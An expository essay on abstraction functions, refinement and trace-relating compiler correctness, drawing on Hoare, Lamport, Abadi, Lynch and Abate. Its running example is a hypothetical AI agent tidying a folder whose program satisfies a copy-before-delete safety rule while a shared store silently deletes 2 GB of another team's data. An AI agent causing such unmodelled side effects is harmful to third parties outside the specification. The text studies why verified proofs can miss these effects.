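# Abstraction functions and unmodelled effects in safety specifications

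## Specifications, traces and abstraction functions

A safety specification is a written statement of what a system must never do. Engineers write specifications for programs, railway signals and, more recently, AI agents, then use proof or testing to check that the system complies. Every specification names only some of a system's states and actions and leaves out the rest, such as the heat of the processor, the age of the disk and the other people on the network. An abstraction function converts a detailed description of what the system did into a shorter one in the specification's terms.

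A proof that a system meets its specification is a proof about a shorter description of the system. This is usually what people want, since a proof that depended on the age of the disk would be useless for a different disk. But the proof does not rule out harm in the part that the specification leaves out.

### States, actions and traces

For example, an owner asks an AI agent, here a language model with software that lets it act on files, to tidy a folder. The folder holds two files, f1 (3 GB) and f2 (4 GB). The owner wants to free the space without losing anything, so the specification has one rule: delete(f) may occur only after copy(f).

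A state records whatever the description keeps track of at one moment. For the folder, it could record which files are still there and which have a copy elsewhere. An action takes the system from one state to another. For example, copy(f1) leaves the folder unchanged and adds f1 to the files that have a copy. States and actions together make up a transition system. In *Forward and Backward Simulations*, Lynch and Vaandrager (1995) call theirs an automaton. It has a set of states, a non-empty set of start states, a set of actions and a set of steps. Each step consists of the state before, the action and the state after. An execution begins in a start state and follows the steps, alternating states and actions.

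Lynch and Vaandrager write τ for an internal action, and they define a trace as what remains of an execution after removing the states and every τ. Other authors use "trace" more loosely, so a qualifier helps. The concrete trace is the full sequence of states and events in one run, at the most detailed level under consideration. The abstract trace is the same run described in the specification's terms.

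Someone must first decide which actions to name. Process algebras, notations for systems that run side by side and interact, made that decision explicit. In *Communicating Sequential Processes*, Hoare (1985) tells the reader to start by deciding which kinds of event are of interest and naming each one. The set of names is the object's alphabet, or action alphabet. A simple vending machine has two events, coin and choc. A more complex one has five, because it takes two kinds of coin, sells two sizes of biscuit and gives a penny in change.

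Hoare calls the choice of alphabet "a deliberate simplification". It leaves out the vending machine's colour and weight, and also some necessary events, such as refilling the chocolates and emptying the coin box, because, he suggests, these do not, or should not, concern the customers. The alphabet therefore depends on a point of view. An alphabet chosen for the person who empties the coin box would include that event and few others.

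He also writes that an object logically cannot engage in an event outside its alphabet, so a machine for selling chocolates could not suddenly deliver a toy battleship. This seems odd as a claim about real machines, because somebody does empty the coin box, and that event is outside the alphabet. It makes sense as a claim about what Hoare calls the process, which is the object's pattern of behaviour so far as the alphabet can describe it and so does not include the machine's coin box.

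He also ignores the exact timing of events, so that the reasoning applies to systems of any speed, and doesn't distinguish events that the object starts from events that somebody else starts. The customer inserts the coin and the machine (perhaps) releases the chocolate, but the alphabet includes both events without recording who started them. The folder's alphabet consists of copy(f1), copy(f2), delete(f1) and delete(f2).

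### Safety properties

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, take a property to be a set of executions. A program has the property when all of its executions belong to the set. Informally, a safety property rules out some "bad thing", an idea they credit to a 1977 paper by Leslie Lamport. Their formal version needs a little notation. Let σ be an infinite execution, σᵢ its first i states, and β any infinite continuation. (A run that stops counts as one that repeats its last state for ever.) Then S is a safety property when

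for every σ outside S there is an i such that, for every β, the sequence σᵢβ is also outside S.

So every violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, gives the same definition for sequences of symbols from an alphabet and uses the term bad prefix for an initial sequence that no continuation can repair. This form suits the folder because its rule is about actions: whenever the i-th action is delete(f), some earlier action is copy(f). The sequence copy(f1), delete(f1), delete(f2) is a bad prefix because its third action removes f2 before any copy of it exists, and a later copy(f2) would not repair the violation. A monitor watching the actions can therefore raise the alarm at the third one, without waiting for the run to end.

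A safety property never requires anything to happen, so an idle agent obeys the folder rule. The owner also wants the folder to be empty eventually, which Alpern and Schneider call a liveness property. However a run has gone so far, some continuation still satisfies such a property. They prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Their definition allows the bad thing to be almost anything that occurs at a definite point. But the sequences must also record it, and the choice of states and actions has already determined what they record.

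### Abstraction functions and refinement

The practice of writing down the map between the two levels predates Hoare's book. It goes back to *Proof of correctness of data representations* (Hoare, 1972), which offered it as a way to simplify proofs about programs. In his acknowledgement, Hoare called the material little more than his "belated understanding and formalisation" of other people's work. His references include a 1971 report by Robin Milner on the related idea of simulation between programs.

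The original problem concerned data. A programmer thinks of a stack, where the last item added is the first removed, while the computer holds an array of numbers and a counter. *Correctness of data structures*, a University of Washington lecture slide that credits the method mainly to Hoare, connects the two with a mapping R from concrete data to abstract stacks. One proves what "push" does to abstract stacks and what the program's version does to the concrete data, then relates the two using R. If the program pushes x, applying R to the new data must give the old stack with x on top.

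R is normally many-to-one. Suppose the counter is 2 and the array holds 7, 2, 9. An array holding 7, 2, 4 with the same counter represents the same stack, because everything past the counter is left over from earlier use. Someone who only pushes and pops cannot tell the two arrays apart, so the difference does not matter to them.

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare say that beginners commonly make the mistake of thinking the mapping is too obvious to write down. They give the example of a linked list whose first entry turns out, on careful reading of the code, to be a dummy. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, make the same point about whole systems, arguing that it is impossible to tell whether one specification implements another without a correspondence between their externally visible states. In their example, the higher-level specification gives a register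 the initial value −3, and the lower-level one gives it the bits 1111100. Those bits mean −3 in one's complement, a convention in which flipping every bit changes the sign, but −4 in two's complement, which nearly all present-day machines use. Whether the lower-level specification implements the higher-level one therefore depends on which convention is used to read the bits.

An abstraction function α maps concrete states, actions or traces to those that can be expressed in the specification. (In Hoare's 1985 book, αP denotes the alphabet of a process P, which is a different use of the letter.) On traces, α can lose detail by merging, when it gives two different concrete events the same name, or by erasing, when it drops an event that has no name in the alphabet. Hoare's book has a restriction operator for erasing events. Restricting the trace ⟨b, c, d, a⟩ to the set {a, c} leaves ⟨c, a⟩.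 All the concrete traces that α maps to the same abstract trace form a fibre, and the specification cannot distinguish between them.

A concrete system meets, or refines, an abstract specification when the specification allows α(t) for every concrete trace t of the system. Abadi and Lamport use the term "implements" and define it similarly, requiring the higher-level specification to allow every externally visible behaviour of the lower-level one. The system may do less than the specification permits, but it may not do more in any way visible through α.

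Lampson (2020) writes in *Lecture 5 notes* that this definition "throws away a lot of information", meaning internal states and actions. Jim Saxe's review at the front of Abadi and Lamport's report illustrates this with a client who orders a box with a certain circuit inside. The client receives a brick of epoxy with the right number of wires sticking out, but a different circuit inside. If every behaviour of the brick produces signals that the ordered circuit could also have produced, the client cannot detect the swap without breaking the brick open. This is a strong guarantee about the signals on the wires, but it does not cover how hot the brick gets.

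Checking every possible run is impractical for most systems, so people usually check single steps instead. Lynch and Vaandrager define a refinement as a function r from concrete states to abstract states that meets two conditions. First, r must map every concrete start state to an abstract start state. Second, for every concrete step from s to s′, there must be a sequence of abstract steps from r(s) to r(s′) with the same external actions. If both conditions hold, every trace of the concrete system is also a trace of the abstract one. Lynch and Vaandrager note that the abstraction mappings used for data types since the 1970s are essentially refinements, which people later applied to concurrent systems.

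### Two programs for one folder

Two programs could do the tidying. Program P copies each file to the agent's own disk and then deletes the original. Program Q copies each file to a shared 10 GB store, where another team already keeps 5 GB of data. When the store is full, it deletes its oldest data to make room.

Both programs produce the sequence copy(f1), delete(f1), copy(f2), delete(f2). Each file is copied before it is deleted, so the rule holds. Nothing else of interest happens under P. Under Q, the store would have to hold 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 GB, which is 2 GB more than it can, and the oldest data belong to the other team.

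| Event in a run of Q | In the action alphabet? | Other team's data | Agent's copies | Total in store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 5 GB | 0 GB | 5 GB |
| copy(f1) | yes | 5 GB | 3 GB | 8 GB |
| delete(f1) | yes | 5 GB | 3 GB | 8 GB |
| store deletes oldest data | no | 3 GB | 3 GB | 6 GB |
| copy(f2) | yes | 3 GB | 7 GB | 10 GB |
| delete(f2) | yes | 3 GB | 7 GB | 10 GB |

Here α loses detail both by merging "write f1 to the agent's own disk" and "write f1 to the shared store" into the single name copy(f1) and by erasing the fourth row of the table. It therefore maps the two runs to the same four-action sequence, so they lie in one fibre.

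The step-by-step method also fails to catch the loss. Let an abstract state consist of the files still in the folder and the files that have a copy, and let the specification permit delete(f) only when f has a copy. For Q, the function r determines the first set from the folder and the second from the agent's part of the store. The start states match, since both files are in the folder and neither has a copy, and each copy and deletion matches too. When the store discards 2 GB of another team's work, f2 is in the folder and f1 has a copy both before and after. Because this event counts as internal and leaves the abstract state unchanged, Lynch and Vaandrager's second condition allows it to be matched by a sequence of no steps, and the proof is valid.

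The specification may simply be a bad one. The formalism allows a better one, because Hoare's alphabets can include events that the agent does not start. If the alphabet included the store's deletions, "the store never deletes another team's data" would be an ordinary safety property, and a run of Q would violate it at the fourth row. But the person who wrote the rule was thinking about the folder's owner, much as Hoare's two-event machine is described from the customer's point of view. For the owner, P and Q are equally good, since either way both files are gone from the folder and both have copies. The other team, which lost 2 GB of data in the run of Q, was not a party to the specification. It remains to explain in what sense P and Q both meet the specification.

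## When two specifications agree relative to an abstraction

P and Q both meet the folder specification in the sense of refinement. Write Traces(C) for the concrete traces of a system C, Traces(A) for the traces that a specification A allows, and α(Traces(C)) for the set that results from translating every trace of C. Then C refines A when

α(Traces(C)) ⊆ Traces(A).

Refinement alone does not make P and Q alike, since an idle agent refines the folder specification too. But the translated runs of P and Q are also identical. Two systems C and D agree relative to α when

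α(Traces(C)) = α(Traces(D)).

If we count only complete runs, P and Q have one each, and both sides of the equation contain only the four-action sequence. The same definition works for two specifications, using the traces each allows. If C and D agree, C refines a given specification exactly when D does, so checking P against the folder rule also checks Q.

### Properties that divide a fibre

Let H be a property, here a set of concrete traces. Someone who knows nothing about C except α(Traces(C)) can always work out whether C has H only if H never divides a fibre, meaning that any two traces with the same image under α are either both in H or both outside it.

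To prove this, suppose H divides a fibre, so that there are traces t in H and t′ outside H with α(t) = α(t′). Consider one system whose only trace is t and another whose only trace is t′. Their images are the same one-element set, so the two systems agree relative to α. But {t} has H and {t′} does not, so no method that uses only the images can correctly determine whether each system has H.

Conversely, suppose H divides no fibre, and let K be the set of images of the traces in H. If α(t) is in K, then t has the same image as some member of H, so t is also in H. So C has H exactly when α(Traces(C)) ⊆ K, which depends only on C's abstract traces. Such an H is an observable property.

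Sprenger (2016), in *Theory Refinement*, uses Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove the corresponding facts about states. He gives three definitions of an observable set of states and shows that they are equivalent. Under one of them, a set H is observable if it contains every state that looks the same to an observer as some state in H.

The same construction works on the folder's traces. Let H be "the store never deletes another team's data". The run of P belongs to H, and its image is the four-action sequence. The set of all runs with that image also contains the run of Q, which does not belong to H. So P and Q are an instance of the {t} and {t′} in the proof, and nobody can tell from the four-action sequence alone whether the other team lost anything.

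The argument covers every trace that α can translate, including traces that no real system would produce, so knowing more about the system can sometimes show that a property holds after all. If the shared store held 20 GB instead of 10, the 12 GB of data would fit, and Q would never force a deletion. But that conclusion would depend on the size of the store, which the folder specification does not mention, and somebody would have to make sure the store stayed that big.

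### Coarser and finer abstractions

An abstraction α is coarser than β, and β is finer than α, when α(t) can be computed from β(t), that is, when there is a function g with α(t) = g(β(t)) for every trace t. Every fibre of β then lies inside a fibre of α. If two systems agree under β, they also agree under α, because applying g to equal sets gives equal sets, but systems that agree under α may still differ under β. All systems with at least one trace agree under a constant abstraction, which is the coarsest, while only systems with exactly the same concrete traces agree under the identity, which is the finest.

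P and Q agree under some abstractions and differ under others. The table's last column gives the fibre test result for "the store never deletes another team's data".

| What α keeps | Image of P's run | Image of Q's run | Do P and Q agree? | Is the property observable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant) | "ran" | "ran" | yes | no |
| Action names | the four actions | the four actions | yes | no |
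| Names and destinations | copies go to the agent's disk | copies go to the shared store | no | no |
| Names and the store's total after each action | 5, 5, 5, 5 GB | 8, 8, 10, 10 GB | no | no |
| Names and the store's deletions, with the owner of the data | the four actions | the four actions and a deletion of the other team's data | no | yes |
| Everything (identity) | the full run | the full run | no | yes |

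An abstraction can separate P from Q and still not make the loss observable. With destinations, Q's run has the same image as a run that writes to a 20 GB store and deletes nothing. With totals, it has the same image as a run in which the other team removes 2 GB of its own data before the agent copies f2. To make the property observable, α has to keep the store's deletions and the owner of what it deletes. It doesn't have to keep the destination of each copy, so an abstraction much coarser than the identity is enough. (Partition refinement, a method that starts with large fibres and splits them only where a stated harm requires it, looks for abstractions like this one.)

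The order is only partial, because destinations can't be computed from totals, nor totals from destinations. The total also depends on what other people put in the store.

Steve Schneider (not Alpern's co-author) reaches the same ordering through testing in *Abstraction and Testing*. A test process runs alongside the process under study, interacts with it only through a set L of visible events, and signals success if it reaches a certain point. Two processes are equivalent on L when exactly the same tests may succeed on both. He concludes that processes equivalent on L are also equivalent on any subset of L, because a test with access to fewer events has less information. When L contains every event, two processes are equivalent exactly when they have the same traces.

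Schneider also shows a difference that traces do not capture. Suppose one process does h and then l, another does only l, and the observer cannot see h. Both have the same visible traces, counting unfinished runs. But if somebody else can refuse h, the first process may never reach l. Similarly, a version of P that waits for an administrator's approval before copying would obey the copy-before-delete rule just as P does, but it might leave the folder full forever.

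Abstractions also compose. Sprenger proves that if one system implements a second through a map π₂, and the second implements a third through π₁, then the first implements the third through π₂ followed by π₁. The combined map is at least as coarse as π₂. A chain of correct refinements is therefore itself a correct refinement, but the combined map drops every detail that any map in the chain drops.

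Lamport (2019), in *Hiding, Refinement, and Auxiliary Variables*, warns that the choice of map can make refinement worthless. For any two specifications, one can add suitable extra variables and find a mapping under which the first implements the second. For example, a program that only deletes f1 and then f2 conforms to the folder rule if α translates its two deletions as copy(f1) and delete(f1). A proof checker would accept this α, although nobody would choose it on purpose. Lamport advises examining the substituted expressions carefully, especially those for the observable variables, before deciding that the theorem is interesting.

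### Proving refinement one step at a time

Lynch and Vaandrager's refinement function is one way to prove refinement step by step. Abadi and Lamport have another, the refinement mapping, which divides each state into an externally visible part and an internal part. Like Lynch and Vaandrager's function, a refinement mapping f from a lower-level specification to a higher-level one takes start states to start states. It also has to meet three other conditions:

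- f leaves the externally visible part of every state unchanged.
- For every lower-level step from s to t, either the higher-level specification has a step from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) = f(t).
- f takes every permitted lower-level run to one that meets the higher-level liveness requirements.

Only the liveness condition involves whole runs. To see that the method is sound, take any run s₀, s₁, s₂, … permitted by the lower-level specification and apply f to each state. The result begins in a start state of the higher-level specification, and each move is either a step it permits or a repetition of the previous state. The result also meets the higher-level liveness requirements and has the same visible part as the original run. So the higher-level specification allows every visible behaviour of the lower-level one.

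The repetitions are stuttering steps, which leave the higher-level specification's state unchanged. Abadi and Lamport consider only specifications for which adding or removing a finite number of repetitions between changes makes no difference.

Lamport illustrates this with a queue. The higher-level specification has one list, and the lower-level one splits it into a front list and a back list. New items join the end of the back list, users take items from the head of the front list, and a Move step transfers an item from the head of the back list to the end of the front list. The mapping appends the back list to the front list. Suppose a user has put in 7 and then 2, and neither has moved yet. The front list is empty, the back list is 7, 2, and the mapping gives 7, 2. After one Move, the front list is 7, the back list is 2, and the mapping still gives 7, 2, so the Move is a stuttering step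 in the higher-level specification.

Sometimes the refinement is correct but no mapping exists. In one of Abadi and Lamport's examples, the higher-level specification keeps a three-bit clock internally, while the lower-level one alternates between displaying 0 and 1, so no function can recover the clock's three bits from the single bit displayed.

Forward simulation avoids this problem by using a relation, so a concrete state can correspond to several abstract ones. In Sprenger's version, every concrete start state needs a related abstract start state. If an abstract state is related to a concrete one and the concrete system takes a step, some abstract step must lead to a state related to the new concrete state. Related states must also give the same observation after translation. For the clock, the relation can pair 0 with the four even values and 1 with the four odd values. When the display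 changes, the three-bit clock advances by one and the new states are still related.

Abadi and Lamport keep the mapping and add variables to the lower-level specification. A history variable records what has happened, which would supply the clock's missing bits. A prophecy variable predicts what will happen, which helps, for instance, when the higher-level specification chooses ten values in advance and the lower-level one chooses each value as it displays it. Abadi and Lamport prove that, under three technical hypotheses, adding such variables always makes a mapping possible if the refinement is correct. Prophecy variables turned out to be hard to use, and in *Prophecy Made Simple* (2020) Lamport and Merz introduce a new kind that they find much easier. Panagiotis Manolios uses a branching-time theory, which considers the choices open at each state as well as complete runs, and shows that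 a refinement map then always exists without Abadi and Lamport's conditions.

These results are about finding a proof when the refinement holds. They do not help with the other team's data, because Q does refine the folder specification relative to α, and no proof technique can recover a difference that α has removed.

### How an unmodelled effect gets into a valid proof

A specification language could hardly do without stuttering. Lamport (2018), in *Stuttering Steps*, considers a clock that displays hours and minutes. A specification requiring the minutes to change at every step would imply that no clock anywhere displays seconds, because a seconds display changes while the minutes stay the same. He treats a state as giving values to all possible variables. A specification mentions a few of them, and the rest may take any value at any time, which makes it possible to specify one system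 without describing the rest of the world.

For the folder specification, these other variables include the contents of the shared store, so the proof for Q could match the store's deletion with no abstract step. In Abadi and Lamport's terms, the deletion is a stuttering step, formally the same as the Move in Lamport's queue. The conditions on f do not distinguish a bookkeeping step from the destruction of somebody's work. Move is harmless because nobody outside the queue depends on how its items are divided between the two lists, but somebody has to know that already, because the proof does not establish it.

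Whether the proof fails when the store discards the other team's data therefore depends on the division between visible and internal state. If the engineer counted those data as externally visible, f would have to leave them unchanged, so the fall from 5 GB to 3 GB would appear in the abstract run and the step could no longer stutter. The engineer would then have to decide which changes to those data the specification permits, and the proof would fail at that step unless the specification permitted the store to discard them.

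Hiding has a similar effect on events. In CSP, the notation from Hoare's book, the hiding operator turns chosen events into internal ones. Lamport hides variables with a form of "there exists". If Spec describes a queue, the formula "there exists a queue such that Spec" is true of a visible behaviour when some sequence of queue contents would account for it. The formula does not specify what the queue actually contained. If the descriptions of Q and of a version of Q with a 20 GB store both hide the store, the two formulas become equivalent, although Q destroys 2 GB of data and the other version destroys none.

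An unmodelled effect can also happen as part of a modelled step, without a separate event. If the store made room as part of the write, the deletion would happen during the step that f matches with copy(f2). The condition on steps would still hold, because f ignores the store.

An abstraction can even hide the repetition of a named action. Lamport points out that if the only visible variable holds the latest operation, removing a 7 from the queue twice in a row looks the same as removing it once and then stuttering. He adds a component that alternates between 1 and −1, so that every operation changes the visible value. Likewise, if the folder's abstract state recorded only the latest action, copying f1 twice in a row would look like copying it once. Under Q, a second separate copy would bring the total to 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 GB, 1 GB more than the store can hold.

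### One abstract action, several concrete ones

An abstraction function gives each concrete event one abstract name or none. But copying a 3 GB file takes many reads and writes, and copy(f1) stands for all of them. In *Action Refinement as an Implementation Relation*, Rensink and Gorrieri instead use a refinement function r that assigns a concrete process to each abstract action. For example, r could replace copy(f1) with start(f1) followed by finish(f1).

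Two specifications that agree may stop agreeing when an action is split into steps. Suppose one specification lets actions a and b run independently, and another requires either a then b, or b then a. Both allow only the sequences ab and ba, so they agree. Now replace a by a₁ followed by a₂. Both specifications allow a₁a₂b and ba₁a₂, but the independent version also allows a₁ba₂, in which b happens in the middle of a.

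Let a be the action of copying f1, and b an edit by the owner that changes both halves of the file. If copying is a single action, the copy contains either the old file or the new one. If copying takes more than one step, the agent can read the first half before the edit and the second half after it, so the copy has an old half and a new half. The agent then deletes f1, as the rule allows, and no intact version is left.

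Much of the earlier work on action refinement responded by moving to models that distinguish independent actions from actions taken in either order. Rensink and Gorrieri instead allow one specification to have several implementations that aren't equivalent. In their example, an agent updates a database that others can query, and they split the update into a request and a confirmation. An implementation that allows queries between the two and one that doesn't are both correct relative to r, so if users need to query the database during an update, somebody must state that requirement separately.

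Broy (1992), in *Compositional Refinement of Interactive Systems*, explains why the problem is hard to avoid in languages such as CSP. Processes in these languages synchronise through their actions, so splitting an action generally changes how the processes wait for each other. His own theory describes components by the streams of messages they exchange, and allows a refinement to change the size of the messages and the number of channels.

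In Rensink and Gorrieri's theory, when the implementation takes the first step of an abstract action a, the specification performs all of a at once. The remaining steps go on a list of pending work, which the implementation must still be able to finish. If a is implemented as a₁ followed by a₂, then "a₁, then a₂ and b in either order" counts as an implementation of "a then b". Rensink and Gorrieri consider this flexibility an advantage, because older theories forced the concrete steps to inherit every ordering between abstract actions. But in the folder example, if a is copy(f1) and b is delete(f1), the agent may start the copy, delete the original and then finish the copy. The relation accepts this as long as the event finish(f1) can still occur, even though there may be nothing left to read.

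An abstraction function has to settle the same question by attaching the name copy(f1) to either start(f1) or finish(f1). (A trace relation, which links abstract and concrete traces many-to-many, can attach the name to the whole interval between them.) The choice affects whether the run start(f1), delete(f1), finish(f1) obeys the rule. If α maps start(f1) to copy(f1) and erases finish(f1), the run becomes copy(f1), delete(f1), which obeys the rule. If α maps finish(f1) to copy(f1) and erases start(f1), the run becomes delete(f1), copy(f1), which breaks the rule at its first action. A rule that protects the file's contents needs the name on finish(f1), while a rule about when copying may begin, such as only after the other team agrees, needs it on start(f1).

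## Which concrete guarantees follow from an abstract proof

The folder's owner has a proof about four abstract actions and wants to know what it implies for the disks that hold the data. People who verify compilers face the same question. A compiler translates a program from a source language, such as C, into a target language, such as machine code. Programmers prefer to prove things about the source program, but the computer runs the machine code, whose traces can contain events that the source language has no name for, such as running out of memory.

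Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*, give a general answer, treating source traces as abstract and target traces as concrete. They calculate what a property of the source program guarantees about the compiled program, and what one must prove about the source to guarantee a given property of the compiled program.

### Trace relations

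An abstraction function gives each concrete trace exactly one abstract description, which is too restrictive for some compilers. In one of Abate and colleagues' examples, a compiler translates a language with both truth values and numbers into a language with only numbers. The compiled program treats 0 as false and any positive number as true. An input of 0 to the compiled program could therefore correspond to either 0 or false in the source, but an abstraction function would allow only one of them.

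A trace relation is a set of pairs, each containing an abstract trace s and a concrete trace t, and s ~ t means that the pair belongs to the set. Each trace can be paired with any number of traces of the other kind. An abstraction function α is the special case in which s ~ t means s = α(t).

Let W be a source program and W↓ its compiled version. A compiler is correct relative to ~ when

for every W and every trace t of W↓, W has a trace s with s ~ t.

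If ~ is equality, this is the usual definition of a correct compiler, under which W↓ does only what W could have done. If s ~ t means s = α(t), the condition becomes α(Traces(W↓)) ⊆ Traces(W), which is refinement. The definition also works for one program at a time. In the folder example, W can be the plan copy(f1), delete(f1), copy(f2), delete(f2), and P or Q can take the place of W↓.

### Guarantees and obligations

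Let K be a set of abstract traces, such as those that obey the copy-before-delete rule, and suppose someone has proved that every trace of W is in K. The concrete guarantee is

G(K) = the set of all t such that s ~ t for some s in K.

Every trace of W is in K, and every trace of W↓ has a counterpart among the traces of W, so every trace of W↓ is in G(K). The compiler's correctness alone guarantees nothing stronger, because any t in G(K) has a counterpart s in K, and a correct compiler may turn a program whose only trace is s into one whose only trace is t.

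Now let H be a set of concrete traces, such as those in which the store never deletes anyone's data. The abstract obligation is

O(H) = the set of all s such that every t with s ~ t is in H.

If every trace of W is in O(H), then every trace of W↓ is in H. No weaker condition on W guarantees this, because any trace s outside O(H) has a counterpart t outside H, and a correct compiler may output a program that produces t.

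The difference between "some" and "every" matters here. For t to satisfy the guarantee, one acceptable description is enough. For s to satisfy the obligation, all its concrete counterparts have to be acceptable. When ~ comes from an abstraction function, O(H) contains exactly those abstract traces whose whole fibre lies inside H, so a property that divides a fibre loses that fibre's abstract trace. (Abate and colleagues write τ̃ for G and σ̃ for O, which have nothing to do with the internal action τ or the execution σ.)

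### Why the formulations are equivalent

Abate and colleagues prove that, for any trace relation, these three statements are equivalent:

- The compiler is correct relative to ~.
- For every W and K, if all traces of W are in K, then all traces of W↓ are in G(K).
- For every W and H, if all traces of W are in O(H), then all traces of W↓ are in H.

The proof depends on one fact about the two mappings:

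G(K) ⊆ H exactly when K ⊆ O(H).

Both sides mean that whenever s ~ t and s is in K, t is in H. Such a pair of mappings is called a Galois connection. The guarantee that K gives is enough for H exactly when K meets the obligation for H.

Substituting O(H) for K makes the right-hand side trivially true, so G(O(H)) ⊆ H. The guarantee that follows from meeting the obligation for H is therefore H or something stronger. Substituting G(K) for H gives K ⊆ O(G(K)), so the obligation for a guarantee is never harder to meet than the property it was derived from.

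Correctness implies the statement about guarantees, as shown above. If the statement about guarantees holds and all traces of W are in O(H), then all traces of W↓ are in G(O(H)), and so in H. Finally, suppose the statement about obligations holds, and let K be the set of W's own traces. Since K ⊆ O(G(K)), all traces of W↓ are in G(K), so each has a counterpart among the traces of W, which is what correctness requires.

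Abate and colleagues checked most of their theorems in Coq, a proof assistant. They also proved that every Galois connection between abstract and concrete properties comes from exactly one trace relation. A compiler's designer can therefore choose the guarantees first and derive the relation from them, defining s ~ t to hold when t is in G({s}).

The longer journal version, *An Extended Account of Trace-relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2021), concedes that readers may find many of the results unsurprising. The mappings are useful mainly because people can calculate them. Working out O(H) for the property of interest can show that a correctness theorem is less reassuring than it looked.

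### Undefined behaviour

The C standard leaves the effect of some operations undefined, such as writing past the end of an array. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, originally had a theorem that gave no guarantee for programs that might perform such an operation. Since 2010, an additional theorem has covered these programs up to the undefined operation. CompCert marks this point with the event Goes_wrong, which ends the trace.

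Abate and colleagues state the theorem as correctness relative to a relation ~, where s ~ t when s = t, or when s is a sequence m followed by Goes_wrong and t begins with m. In the second case, the compiled program may do anything after m.

Suppose a source program prints A and then goes wrong. It meets the obligation for "B never appears before A", because every sequence that begins with A has that property. It does not meet the obligation for "B never appears", because one possible continuation after it goes wrong prints B, even though the program contains no instruction to print B.

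The same reasoning covers events that no source program can produce. Machine code has instructions that a compiler never uses, and some could be dangerous, such as one that writes to the hard drive. Abate and colleagues show that proving such an event never happens requires proving exactly that the source program never goes wrong. If the program can go wrong, the relation permits any of these events after it does.

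The folder specification could have a gap of this kind if it doesn't define what happens when the agent deletes a file that is no longer there. If a plan deleted f1 twice, the specification would then allow any behaviour after the second deletion, including emptying the shared store.

### Running out of memory

CakeML is a verified compiler for a dialect of ML. Its compiled programs can run out of memory, which its source programs can't do, so a concrete trace may end with an event, Resource_limit_hit, that never appears in a source trace. A source trace s is related to a concrete trace t, written s ~ t, when s = t or when t is an initial part of s followed by Resource_limit_hit.

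For s to be in O(H), H must contain s and every run that begins like s and then stops for lack of memory. If H is the property "never runs out of memory", the obligation O(H) is empty, because for every s, some run that begins like s runs out. Every program has at least one trace, so no program can meet this obligation, and reasoning about source programs cannot establish that the compiled program has enough memory. Abate and colleagues say this is to be expected, since the source level does not account for memory.

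The relation preserves other properties. When it is applied to the folder, with the agent's own disk as the limited resource, the copy-before-delete rule still holds because stopping early cannot move a deletion ahead of its copy. Abate and colleagues prove that this relation maps safety properties to safety properties in both directions. The owner also wants the folder to be empty eventually, but the agent might run out of disk space before it finishes its first copy, so the obligation for that property is also empty.

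They tried the relation on two small compilers of their own. One is a variant of Xavier Leroy's compiler from a simple language to a stack machine, in which the machine fails once its stack reaches a certain size. In the proof, whenever the source program takes a step, the machine either emits the same event and continues, or fails without emitting anything.

### One output sent as several

A guarantee can also be trivial. In another of Abate and colleagues' examples, a source program can send a nested pair such as ⟨4, ⟨6, ⟨5, 7⟩⟩⟩ in a single action. A target program can send only one number at a time, so the compiled program sends 4, 6, 5 and 7 in turn. A source program that sends ⟨4, 6⟩ and then ⟨5, 7⟩ compiles to the same four actions.

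If a source program never sends the number 9, then neither does the compiled program. But nothing follows about the compiled program from the fact that the source never sends ⟨4, ⟨6, ⟨5, 7⟩⟩⟩, because the target sequence 4, 6, 5, 7 could also come from sending ⟨4, 6⟩ and then ⟨5, 7⟩. Adding actions for opening and closing brackets to the target traces would distinguish the two cases.

Copying a file in several steps raises the same issue. Suppose the relation allows copy(f1) to be placed anywhere between start(f1) and finish(f1). The run start(f1), delete(f1), finish(f1) then has two descriptions, "copy, delete" and "delete, copy". The copy-before-delete rule doesn't exclude this run, because the first description obeys the rule. Let H be "f1 is never deleted before its copy has finished". The trace copy(f1), delete(f1) is not in O(H), because it describes this run, which violates H. So the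 rule does not protect the file's contents under this relation.

### Relations that make every compiler correct

The definition does not require the relation to be sensible. It allows the total relation, under which every abstract trace is a counterpart of every concrete trace. Any trace of W↓ then has a counterpart among the traces of W, whatever the compiler does, so every compiler counts as correct.

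Under the total relation, G(K) contains every concrete trace if K contains even one abstract trace, and O(H) is empty unless H contains every concrete trace, so no abstract proof guarantees anything about the concrete system.

Abate and colleagues give a second example that is harder to spot. Let s ~ t hold when there is some program W that produces s and whose compiled version produces t. Every compiler is again correct under this relation, even though it looks like a reasonable restriction. If the compiler turned the folder plan into two bare deletions, the relation would pair the plan's four actions with those two deletions. Lamport warned that a suitable refinement mapping can connect any two specifications, and the same is true of relations.

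Full abstraction, an older criterion for secure compilers, requires two source programs to be indistinguishable to every source environment exactly when their compiled versions are indistinguishable to every target environment. According to the talk *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2020), full abstraction implies one of the trace-relating criteria, but only for "crazy" relations that depend on the compiler. Anyone who relies on this result therefore still has to trust the compiler.

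Every compiler is correct relative to some relation, but Abate and colleagues leave open when a given compiler has a most precise one. They add that more precision isn't always better, because it may conflict with the compiler's efficiency.

### The shared store

In the run of Q, the store deletes its oldest data, an event we call *evict*. The folder's action alphabet has no name for it.

Under the simplest relation, s ~ t when removing every evict from t leaves s. Abate and colleagues study a relation of the same form, for a target language with an extra output event that stands for dangerous operations such as writing to the hard drive. When evicts are erased, the concrete counterparts of the four-action plan are the same four actions in the same order, with any number of evicts inserted anywhere. The copy-before-delete rule therefore yields the same rule as its concrete guarantee, with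 evicts permitted everywhere.

Now let H be "no evict". Every abstract trace has a concrete counterpart that contains an evict, so O(H) is empty. Therefore no proof about the abstract actions can establish H for any program, even P, which never touches the store.

To give a stronger guarantee, the abstraction has to keep information relevant to evictions. Let each copy action include the file's size in GB, so the plan becomes copy(f1, 3), delete(f1), copy(f2, 4), delete(f2). The 10 GB store starts with 5 GB free, so let s ~ t hold when (1) erasing every evict from t leaves s, and (2) t contains an evict only if s copies more than 5 GB in total.

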